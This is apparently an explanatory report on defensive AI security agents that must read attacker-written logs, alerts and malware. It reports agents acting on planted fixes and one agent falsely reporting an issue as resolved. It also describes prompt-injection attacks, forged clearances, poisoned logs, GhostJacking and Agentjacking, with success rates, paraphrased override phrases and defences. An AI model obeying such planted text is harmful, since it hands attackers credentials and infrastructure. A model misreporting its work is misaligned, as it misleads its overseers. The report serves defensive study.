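# Defensive AI Agents Among Hostile AI Agents

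## What defensive agents do and why they must read hostile content

A defensive AI agent is an AI system that detects, analyses, deceives or acts against adversaries. Organisations use such agents to sort security alerts, inspect suspicious files, gather intelligence about attackers, moderate online platforms and run decoy systems. Most of this work is reading things that an adversary wrote or could have written, such as the records an intrusion leaves behind or the code of a suspected virus. Hostile content is any text, file or record that an adversary can write and a defensive agent will read. The agent must read this content to do its job, but adversaries, who increasingly work through AI agents themselves, can use it to attack the agent.

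### Models, agents and the systems they watch

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It can write an answer, a computer program or a plan by adding one piece after another, but it produces only text. Engineers let it act by wrapping it in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and control loop. An agent is a model together with its harness.

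The harness first gives the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. For example, the call might request a search for every login by one account in the past day. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model predicts the next step from all the text so far. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit. The agent can therefore do only what the harness allows its tool calls to do, and it chooses each action from one growing text that contains both the operator's instructions and whatever the tools returned.

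Many defensive agents work alongside a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. The team depends on a log store, a central database of records of logins, running programs, network connections and emails. Detection rules search the store and raise an alert when something matches. Someone must then do triage, which means deciding which alerts, files or posts are malicious and which need attention first. The base rate, the share of untested items that are malicious, is usually low, so analysts spend much of their time closing false alarms.

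### The jobs

| Job | What the agent reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | Alerts, log records, emails that staff report as suspicious | Close an alert, pass it to a person, isolate a machine, lock an account |
| Code and file inspection | Programs, scripts, documents, software packages | Run the file in isolation, give a verdict, block it |
| Threat intelligence | Security articles, forums, leaked data, other firms' reports | Write reports, add detection rules, extend blocklists |
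| Moderation | Posts, messages and profiles, on some networks written by other AI agents | Remove posts, restrict or ban accounts |
| Honeypots (systems with no legitimate users, built to attract attackers and record what they do) | Commands and files from whoever breaks in | Reply with invented output, record the session, raise an alert |

Agents vary widely in how much they may do without asking. At the permissive end, Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* describes St. Luke's University Health Network, a hospital group with 15 campuses and about 25,000 employees. Its agent triages phishing alerts (reports of fraudulent emails) and closes false positives with no human involved, and the group reports saving close to 200 analyst hours a month. That figure comes from a customer story by Microsoft, which sells the agent, and it doesn't measure how many real attacks the agent closed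 by mistake. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody looks at closed alerts.

Threat intelligence agents can also help determine an organisation's defences. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presents a Microsoft product that turns a single article about a threat into checks of the organisation's exposure, detection rules and a prioritised list of fixes. An outsider's article can therefore influence what a company looks for and what it fixes first.

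### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from data

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model as its user. Defensive agents mostly face indirect injection, in which the text arrives in material the model was asked to process, such as a web page or an email.

The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor who types the right characters can add commands of their own. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text.

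Language models offer no equivalent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads defenders to expect the same sort of fix, as McHugh (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. In its view, current models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so some risk may always remain. The NCSC describes the problem as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that holds permissions, acts on others' behalf and can mistake whose wishes it is carrying out.

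Developers put special markers around the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tool calls, and they train models to give each its proper weight. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency to weigh them correctly, whereas a database follows a fixed rule. Attackers target this tendency directly. The techniques McHugh catalogues include forging the markers and declaring the original task finished so that whatever follows looks like a new one.

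A defensive agent that resists injections nearly every time may still not be reliable enough. Suppose an injection succeeds one time in a hundred. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A model may reject the same wording every time, while an attacker who learns from failures may do much better than this estimate. But an attacker can send more emails with little effort, and a defensive agent has to read them.

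A defensive agent has to read untrusted text because its job is to examine what strangers send. A company can restrict a purchasing assistant to approved suppliers' catalogues and lose little, but a defensive agent would lose most of its evidence if everything an attacker could have written were removed. Even logs written by the organisation's own machines contain a lot of text that strangers chose. For example, when someone tries to log in under an invented username, that username appears in the record of the failure. It is more practical to track provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who could have written it. The agent can use provenance to identify which parts of a record to distrust, but not to determine whether those parts are true.

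### What an attacker can want from a defensive agent

An adversary who knows that an agent will read certain material can pursue four aims.

- Make it miss something: a malicious program contains a note asking any AI that examines it for a clean verdict.
- Make it believe something false: an intruder plants records that put the blame on an innocent employee's account.
- Hijack it, so that it uses its own permissions for the attacker: a reported email induces the triage agent to forward other people's messages to an outside address.
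- Stop it working: a web page feeds the agent text without end, until it runs out of time or money.

A missed attack also involves a false belief, but it is treated separately because it leads the agent to do nothing. An agent that wrongly believes the innocent employee is guilty may lock them out, in which case the defence itself does the damage.

There is evidence of three of the four outside the laboratory. McHugh reports that the security company Check Point found a malware sample in circulation with an injection meant to make AI-assisted analysis wrongly classify it as benign. McHugh also lists suppressed alerts, skipped escalations and rewritten findings as goals for attacks on a SOC's agents, but presents these as extensions of the class rather than observed cases.

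The clearest case of hijacking in McHugh's paper is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attack arrived as one long email that repeated its instructions under many topic headings, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve some part of it whatever the user asked about. Copilot could then leak data it already had permission to see. The attacker didn't have to break a password or talk the model out of a refusal. Like Copilot, an agent that triages phishing reports reads strangers' emails while it has access to internal data, which is the combination EchoLeak exploited.

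Google also found a real endless page when it searched the public web for injections. Hidden text on a site steered AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. The author was probably trying to keep AI agents off the site, but the same trick would delay an agent investigating the site.

McHugh's analysis also implies that controlling outbound traffic is not a sufficient defense. A data thief needs a return channel to get the stolen data out, and a defender can watch or close it. But an attacker who only wants the agent to say "benign" succeeds as soon as the agent gives that wrong verdict, so blocking every outgoing connection would not prevent the attack.

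### Prompt injection and cover stories

An attacker can also use a cover story to deceive an agent without giving it any instruction. A cover story is false but coherent context that makes malicious evidence look innocent.

In an invented case, a script on a company's server copies the customer database to an outside address every night, and a triage agent has to decide whether the resulting alert matters. An attacker using a prompt injection adds a comment to the script to tell automated reviewers to record it as safe. The attacker could instead use a cover story, naming the script after a well-known backup product, filing a maintenance ticket about a move to a new storage supplier, and registering the outside address under a name that resembles the supplier's.

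An agent that never obeyed planted instructions would be safe from the comment but could still close the alert because of the ticket. It would be following its operator's orders exactly, because triage means weighing context. A human analyst could make the same mistake. A filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI wouldn't catch the ticket either, because the ticket contains none. A fact the attacker could not have written would help, such as the purchasing department's own list of suppliers, provided the attacker has no access to it.

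The two methods are easy to combine. McHugh calls the ordinary-looking document that transports an injection a "carrier", and it partly serves to get the injection past a human reader. A cover story is roughly a carrier without an injection. An agent that scores well in an experiment that plants only instructions may still be easy to mislead, because the experiment measures only resistance to instructions.

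### How hostile the surroundings are

Attackers began using agents routinely in the second half of 2026, and the best-documented tool is ARTEX. A Chinese researcher released it in July as a framework for penetration testing, which is the use of authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The user sets a goal and AI agents pursue it. The developer later withdrew the code from GitHub, but *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that others had already copied it. At least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

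Microsoft published several reports on ARTEX in November. *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that one criminal group first used it against financial firms in October. *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for credentials that applications use to identify themselves to other services. The attackers' agents then used those credentials to act inside the organisations that had exposed them. In late November, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that used the tool to speed up work they already did: mapping networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. Greig adds that they include state-backed groups from China and North Korea.

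Microsoft's researchers, whom Greig quotes, found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, but found that it could go from reconnaissance to lasting privileged access "in a matter of minutes". By default it doesn't try to hide, and its most reliable signature is a burst of varied requests, sent faster than any person could send them. Its users do vary their network address and their user agent string, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website. Web servers commonly log this string, so ARTEX's users already choose some of the text that a triage agent will read. Nothing in these accounts shows them using that text to attack the agent.

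Attackers using a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, moved quickly through an internet provider's network. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) takes its timings from Microsoft's analysis. Within seven minutes of the first recovered command, the operation was querying subscriber records, and by 13 minutes it had put remote-control programs on three more servers. When direct connections out of the network failed, it used a captured server as a relay. A person may have been guiding the operation, and the timings exclude any preparation. Still, a SOC that takes an hour to open an alert would have opened this one after the data was gone, which is a strong reason to let an agent triage first and act on what it finds.

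The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured what the strongest models can do alone on Zero Energy, a test network that simulates a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the designers planted no route in, unlike in the small, weakly defended network that a model first completed in April. The models had to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research part of the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

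Nobody was defending the network, though. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits that AISI set out. The range ran automated protection on its machines but had no SOC and no incident response, human or AI. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The result is good evidence that a model can break into a well-built network cheaply and without help, but it doesn't show whether the model could do so while a defensive agent watched the logs, or whether it would try to deceive that agent.

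Evidence on how often attackers use indirect prompt injection is thinner. The best primary source is a Google scan published in April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. Most matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases. Google therefore had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and whether the text fitted its page, and then had people review the results. Much of what remained was pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and notices telling AI agents to stay away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways.

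Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count with that figure, so readers cannot calculate what share of pages carries an attack. The security firm Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and saw this as a sign of organised tooling, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither team saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, and a crawl of public pages does not reach private logs, mailboxes or malware collections, where defensive agents do much of their reading.

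## Triaging alerts and logs that attackers can write to

Attackers can write parts of the records that a triage agent reads, even when their attack fails. Suppose someone attempts SQL injection against a website. A web application firewall, which filters requests to the site, blocks the request and records it, including the attacker's text, because an investigator may need it. A detection rule raises an alert on that record, the harness copies the record into the model's input, and the model reads the injection attempt along with everything else the attacker put in the request.

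The model may then produce a label such as "benign", a written summary for an analyst, or a tool call that changes something. Planted text can distort any of these outputs, and the harm is greater when no person checks the output before it takes effect.

### Which parts of a record an outsider writes

| Part of the record | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Time, server name, rule that matched, action taken | The defender's own systems |
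| Source address | The attacker, but only from among machines it can send from |
| Web address requested, user agent string, referring page, body of the request | The attacker, almost freely |
| Username in a failed login, name looked up in DNS (the internet's address book) | The attacker, almost freely |
| Names of files requested from or written to cloud storage, and search terms used there | Whoever makes the request |

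The cloud storage fields come from *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which treats such logs as untrusted input to any model that reads them. An attacker can fill many of these fields without an account or any prior access. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the request that carries the attack also carries the text meant to hide it, so the attacker needs no separate step to deliver that text.

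LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* gives an early demonstration, with log entries dated August 2025. LevelBlue put an instruction in the user agent string for any summariser to replace the request's source address with another one and not mention the change. The model reported the false address. The attack also worked when the instruction was in the requested web address and, with a second model, in the username typed at a remote login. An analyst who relied on such a summary would investigate or block the wrong machine. LevelBlue shows only single outputs from unnamed models, so the demonstration doesn't establish how often the attack works.

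The planted text must also reach the model. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) explains that a single incident can produce millions of log entries, far more than a model can take in. Its system therefore runs targeted queries, calculates totals and passes on only selected material. This reduces the attacker's chances because a total, such as a count of failed logins, can't contain a planted sentence. The text can still reach the model if the system passes on a copied log line that contains it.

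### How planted text changes labels, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang measured the problem using gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the analyst. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing and scanning. They planted text in one randomly chosen field that outsiders can write to in each malicious entry and left the 80 benign entries unchanged. The model had no tools. They assumed the attacker knew that a language model would read the logs but did not know its prompt.

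They tried four classes of attack:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and call the entry benign.
- A persona hijack poses as a note from someone with authority, such as a SOC administrator, who has supposedly cleared the entry.
- Context manipulation imitates the formatting around the data, for example with a false end to the log followed by a ready-made verdict.
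- An obfuscated payload is an override with a prefix that makes it look like encoded text.

The model labelled each entry, summarised it, or recommended a response. A planted instruction succeeded against labelling if the model called a malicious entry benign, and against recommendations if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. It succeeded against summaries if the summary followed the instruction, left out the attack, or concluded without support that the entry was benign.

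Each attack was tested on each task against four defences. The "naive" version pasted the fields into the prompt with only a brief description of the model's role. The "structured" version wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The "sanitised" version added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the text reached the model. The "constrained" version used the structured prompt without the filter and forced the output into fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The four attacks, three tasks and four defences gave 48 conditions.

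The persona hijack and context manipulation did nearly all the damage. The table gives their success rates.

| Defence | Label: forged authority | Label: forged formatting | Summary: forged authority | Summary: forged formatting | Advice: forged authority | Advice: forged formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Structured | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
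| Sanitised | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Constrained | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

Direct overrides never produced a benign label under any defence. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to safety training, which is well known to target the phrase asking a model to ignore its instructions. Overrides still spoiled up to 15% of summaries. The obfuscated payloads failed everywhere, but they contained readable text behind a false prefix, so the result doesn't cover instructions that are actually encoded.

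The failed override attempts also serve as a rough control. If gpt-4o-mini had been unable to recognise the underlying attacks, it would have labelled some of those entries benign too. Pandey and Bhujang argue that when an entry contains a forged clearance, the model still detects the signs of an attack but gives more weight to the supposed administrator's word. Administrators in a real SOC do clear known false alarms, so such a note is plausible evidence if the model ignores where it came from.

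Constraining the output was less effective against this attack than the structured prompt alone, with 33% of malicious entries labelled benign instead of 15%. That gap is probably too large to be sampling error. Fixed labels limit what the model can write, but it has already read the forged note when it chooses one. The paper also suggests that a choice between two labels pushed doubtful cases towards benign, although its description of the defence lists three labels, including "suspicious". The smaller difference between the structured prompt (15%) and the sanitised version (22%) could be chance.

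Summaries were the weakest task overall. Forged formatting succeeded 96% of the time against the naive version, but none of those summaries explicitly labeled the activity benign. The model usually left out the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a monitor that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed them all. Attacks succeeded more often against summaries than labels partly because the scoring gave summaries more ways to fail. This broader test is sensible because an analyst who reads a summary that omits the attack has no reason to open the record.

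Across all attacks and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with the naive version to 17.3% with structured prompts, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages include two attacks that almost never worked, which an attacker would drop. For the other two, the average fell only from about 51% to 24%.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that decides each case by a fixed calculation based on success rates from earlier research. It lets other people test their software without paying for a model. The program predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious entries under the naive version, but they suppressed none. It came close on forged formatting in naive summaries, predicting 95% against the observed 96%, but underestimated how well that attack would survive the defences. The correlation between predicted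 and real success rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for advice. Published attack rates, including those for gpt-4o-mini, go out of date as developers train models against known attacks.

### How many attacks go missing

If an agent separately labelled 1,000 malicious events, each with a forged clearance, then at the measured rates it would label 680 of them benign with the naive prompt and 150 with the structured prompt. Each rate is based on 120 entries, so the plausible ranges are roughly 600 to 760 missed events for the naive prompt and 90 to 210 for the structured one. Marking the fields as untrusted takes little effort and catches about 530 more events in this example, but a SOC that automatically closed everything labelled benign would still miss the remaining 150.

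An intrusion usually leaves several records, and an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must get all of them past the agent. If the attacker had an independent 68% chance of suppressing each of five records, all five would be suppressed about 15% of the time (0.68⁵). If the chance per record were 15%, this would happen less than once in 10,000 attempts. The real chances are higher, because an attacker who finds wording that works can repeat it in every record. Still, hiding a whole intrusion is harder than hiding one event. Getting the agent to take a harmful action is easier, since one success may be enough.

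### From a wrong label to a wrong action

An agent with tools can change a system based on a false belief. It reads a record, diagnoses the problem, picks a remedy and calls the tool that applies it. An attacker only needs to influence the diagnosis or the choice of remedy, because the agent then applies the remedy with its own permissions.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested this on agents that repair IT systems. These agents read much the same logs as a SOC agent but look for faults as well as attacks. In the attack, a program explores the target's public website and sends malformed requests to cause errors. The requests contain text that gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and a matching remedy, such as installing software from a source the attacker controls. Enough errors (in these tests, more than 100 web errors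 within a minute) set off an alert, which starts the agent. The attacker therefore chooses both what the agent reads and when.

The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials, which covered three applications, two kinds of agent, two models and three harmful remedies. It worked 96% of the time on GPT-4o and 84% on the newer GPT-4.1. Success meant the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's remedy. Another model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

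Ordinary prompt injections delivered in the same way never succeeded, and in 53.6% of those runs the agent correctly identified a malicious actor. The successful text suggested a solution to the problem the agent was already working on, so the agent didn't have to abandon its task. Prompt injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta failed to stop it reliably. The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. A person reviewing the recommendation would see accurate inside information and might trust the rest.

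Attackers can also fake permission to get an agent to take a harmful action. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) gave network agents tickets, logs and chat messages that claimed a manager or supplier had already approved a change. They tested three small open models on 80 attack scenarios, for 240 attempts in total. Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action 82.5% of the time. Telling them to be careful reduced this to 25.6%, and marking the untrusted text reduced it to 18.3%. Using a second model call to judge the proposed action without seeing the untrusted text reduced it to 10%.

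Banning the tool that changes configurations reduced unsafe actions to 5% but also blocked every legitimate change. The best defence was a program that looked up each change in the organisation's approval records and checked the device, tool, exact change and time window. It allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attempts, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and it let through all the approved changes. The test assumed that attackers could not alter the approval records. Where that assumption holds, the comparison is strong evidence that an agent should look up permission in a system that outsiders can't write to, rather than rely on a ticket or log entry.

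### GhostJacking and Agentjacking

The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the best models of 2026. A newer system resisted a real attempt in February 2026, when an attacker operating as an AI agent opened two issues in a public code repository of the monitoring company Datadog, where Anthropic's Claude sorted incoming issues. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), the attacker used the text to try to make Claude relabel every issue, give the attacker control over code reviews and post a message to the company's chat. Claude identified the issue as malicious and continued its normal triage. The injected instructions were open commands to do things unrelated to triage, the kind of injection that also failed against the repair agents.

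Less obvious text has worked on newer models. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the security startup Tenet presented GhostJacking, a set of attacks that plant instructions in logs and alerts. The main demonstration used Cloudflare, which runs firewalls and other services for a large share of the web. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how it worked:

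1. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block, with text in the user agent string that imitates a scanner's report of a DNS problem.
2. The firewall blocks the request and logs the text.
3. Someone asks an AI agent to review the blocked events. The agent can read the logs through one connection and change Cloudflare settings through another.
4. The agent "fixes" the reported problem by changing the DNS records that direct the company's web traffic and email, and sends both to the attacker.

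According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved. Tenet demonstrated the attack on the coding tool Cursor and says it also worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. If this means ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and even 60% would be alarming for an agent that controls a company's domain.

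The other two demonstrations used fake error reports. Datadog gives websites a key for sending in data from visitors' browsers, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys exposed online. Anyone with such a key can submit a false error with a recommended fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's command, which stole cloud credentials. Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software, has a similar public key. Its AI agent, Seer, read a false report and adopted the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then received the fix as Seer's conclusion, trusted it, and ran the malicious code.

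Tenet had described the Sentry attack in June and called it Agentjacking. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and said it had confirmed that more than 100 real targets were exploitable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Zerberos, a security blog, adds that the agents ran the code even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data. The attack did not violate access controls, because the developer had permission to read the error, run a command and use internal systems, and the agent was working under the developer's identity.

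These results come from a company that sells protection for AI agents, and Tech Jacks Solutions notes that nobody had independently reproduced the Agentjacking figures. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that all the reported GhostJacking attacks took place in controlled laboratory tests. Tech Jacks Solutions warns of active exploitation of the Sentry flaw up to 21 June, but neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek reports any criminal use.

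Estimates of how many companies are exposed also vary. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500. This is a much better guide than the opening claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The figures supporting that claim only count companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), and the attack also requires an agent that reads the logs and can act on them.

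Tenet reported the flaws to all three companies in June. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Sentry replied that the problem was "technically not defensible" at the level of its platform. Callahan writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. SC Media quotes no reply from Cloudflare or Datadog and gives only Tenet's account that the companies fixed what they could and accept that they cannot remove the underlying weakness. That position is partly reasonable, because a firewall that deleted the attacker's text would destroy evidence, and Cloudflare cannot make another company's agent read that text safely. But Sentry and Datadog could do more to distinguish reports sent by verified software from reports that anyone could have sent.

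Tenet also used one AI session to write an attack and a separate one as the target. Each refusal helped show what wording the target would accept, until the attack worked. Pandey and Bhujang gave their attacker no such feedback, so their rates may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Newer models might also resist their fixed phrases better, which rerunning all 48 conditions on current models would test. Measuring the effect of persistence would require an attacker who adapts.

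Tests on ordinary logs don't show how well a model resists text that attackers plant in them. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five frontier models on more than 50 scenarios from Linux and Windows machines and studied how errors change with model size, prompt and data format. The results are useful for choosing a triage model based on its skill at reading logs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, warns that tests using only clean and authoritative incident descriptions probably overstate how much autonomy is safe.

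### What the agent should write and what it may close

Labels are usually a better basis for automatic decisions than free-text summaries. Software can compare a label with the original alert's severity and send disagreements to a person, while a missing sentence in a summary is hard to detect. But some attacks corrupt labels more often than summaries. In the gpt-4o-mini experiment, forged authority corrupted 68% of labels and 49% of summaries under the naive version. A sensible design has the model produce a label for routing and a summary for the analyst, and shows the original record next to the summary with the outsider-written fields clearly marked.

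Masking those fields works well for IT repair. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that replaces each outsider-written value with a neutral name, such as a numbered user, before the agent sees it. The filter finds these fields by sending a unique marker through the application and checking where it appears in the logs. When they reran their attacks with the filter, none succeeded. A repair agent rarely needs the outsider's exact words, but a security agent often does, because the suspicious fragment in a blocked request may be the only evidence of what the attacker tried. Conventional detection software could inspect that fragment and give the model only the name of the matching attack type. This would protect the model, but it would miss anything the software doesn't recognise.

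Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict. They didn't test this, and a citation alone wouldn't help much, because a deceived model could cite the forged clearance. The citation is useful when a program checks it. The program can reject a verdict supported only by a user agent string or an attempted username, since an outsider could have written either. A benign verdict that rests on an approved change in the organisation's own records deserves more trust.

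An attacker who has broken in may be able to forge whole records, so the check should draw on more than one source. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs attacks from several kinds of log. Adding false records of network connections reduced its precision by 8.7 percentage points, but comparing those records with other logs limited the damage. This protection weakens if the attacker controls all the sources.

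A SOC must still decide which alerts the agent may close alone. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts is a weak safeguard when few alerts are malicious. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are malicious and carry forged clearances. If the agent wrongly closes 15% of those 10, as it did with the structured prompt, it misses 1.5 a day among roughly 990 correct closures. A person who rechecks a random 5% of closures would find one of these mistakes about every 13 days. It would be better for that person to check closures that relied on text written by outsiders, or alerts where the agent's label contradicts a high-severity detection rule.

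In the agents Cloudflare (2026) built for its own managed security service, conventional software collects the evidence, models interpret it, and human analysts receive the recommendations. This cautious design limits the harm from a bad verdict, but it keeps people involved in every case, and a SOC with thousands of alerts a day may not have enough analysts.

A workable compromise is to let an agent raise the priority of any alert but close only low-severity ones, and only when the reason for closing them comes from a source that outsiders can't write to. Attackers could respond by flooding the SOC with events that the agent must escalate, so the software should group similar alerts before a person sees them. Blocked web requests are good candidates for automatic closure because the firewall has already stopped them and a mistake usually does little harm, provided the agent that reads them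 can't change anything else. In the GhostJacking demonstration, the firewall had blocked every request, but the damage was still possible because the agent could edit DNS records.

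## Inspecting suspicious files and code

An agent that inspects suspicious programs starts with much less trustworthy material than an agent that triages alerts. An attacker who writes a program controls nearly all of it, including its instructions, embedded text and recorded compilation date. The defender's own software creates log records, so an attacker who plants text in one controls only a few fields.

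### How an agent examines a program

Malware usually reaches a security team as a binary, a file of processor instructions that a compiler produces from human-readable source code. Analysts can study the binary without running it (static analysis) or run it on an isolated machine and record what it does (dynamic analysis).

A typical agent begins with static analysis. Conventional software extracts the file's strings, or readable text, such as web addresses and error messages. It lists the operating system functions that the program imports, which may include functions for recording keystrokes or capturing the screen. It also collects metadata, such as the version number, manufacturer's name and compilation date. A decompiler can turn the processor's instructions back into something close to source code.

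A whole binary is usually too long for a model's input, so the harness passes on only selected material from it. The model then infers what the program probably does. Imports for recording keystrokes, together with an unfamiliar web address, suggest spyware, but a remote technical support tool may have the same imports for innocent reasons. The model gives a verdict, often with a confidence score and an explanation for the analyst. Some agents can also decompile more of the program or run it before giving a verdict.

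Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how models took on a larger role in analyzing suspicious code. Analysts first used models to explain code inside their existing tools. Automated services then began to explain whole binaries in seconds, and by mid-2025 general-purpose models were operating the analysis tools, sometimes with permission to run commands. Any of these models can give a wrong verdict if deceived, and one that can run commands may also start the attacker's program.

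### Which evidence an author can forge

| Evidence | What it takes to forge |
|---|---|
| Strings, product name, version number, compilation date, file size | Almost nothing |
| Source code or documentation supplied with a binary | Almost nothing, because the binary need not come from that source |
| A harmless-looking list of imports | Some programming, because a program can look up functions while it runs |
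| A harmless-looking test run | Some programming, so that the program recognises the test machine and does nothing |
| A valid signature from a known company | The company's secret signing key, or a way to get the company to sign the file |

A digital signature is a code calculated from the file's contents with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed contents. Anyone can also add a string stating that a file is signed, so the agent's tools must check the signature itself and who signed it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor with an "ad hoc" signature, which doesn't identify any company. Even a valid signature from a known company only shows who approved the file, and attackers sometimes steal signing keys.

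If a program sends saved passwords to a stranger during a test, the agent has good reason to call it malicious, whatever its strings contain. A test run with no suspicious behaviour is much weaker evidence that a program is safe. The malware in Check Point's report checked for signs of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that analysts often use for testing), such as typical manufacturer names and network addresses. It also stopped if it was run from outside a specific folder.

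*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses these differences to rank how strongly evidence supports a claim. Text found in a file shows only that the text is there. If the program's code refers to the text, or can reach the function in question, the agent has grounds for a hypothesis. To confirm a claim, the agent needs code structure or recorded behaviour that bears on that particular claim. A tool can also reliably record untrustworthy content. For example, a network monitor may correctly record that a program sent a message that the attacker wrote.

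### The first attempts found in circulation

The first known malware to include instructions for an AI analyst was crude. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Its author had apparently named it Skynet. It contained text telling any model that read it to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. McHugh cites this sample as evidence of attackers seeking a clean verdict.

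Check Point Research tested the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished. It gathered private files but only printed them to the screen, so it may have been an experiment that never infected anyone.

The security company Koi examined a package that did reach users, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2. It was on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and imitated a popular tool for checking code style. One line of its code stored a sentence with an instruction to forget everything the reader knew and an assurance that the code was legitimate and tested. The program never used that sentence, so its only plausible purpose was to influence an AI reviewer.

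The package ran automatically when installed, collected the passwords and keys stored in the computer's environment settings, and sent them to the attacker. It had no code-checking functions. It had almost 17,000 downloads, although download counts include downloads by automated systems and don't show how many people lost data.

Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a security tool. The attacker had a simpler way to avoid warnings, which was to keep publishing new versions. A public project had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but vulnerability databases listed only that version. A program without any AI would have caught the new releases by comparing each one with version 1.1.6.

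Later samples use more elaborate text. The Mac backdoor, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea, contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI analyst abandon its work or refuse to continue.

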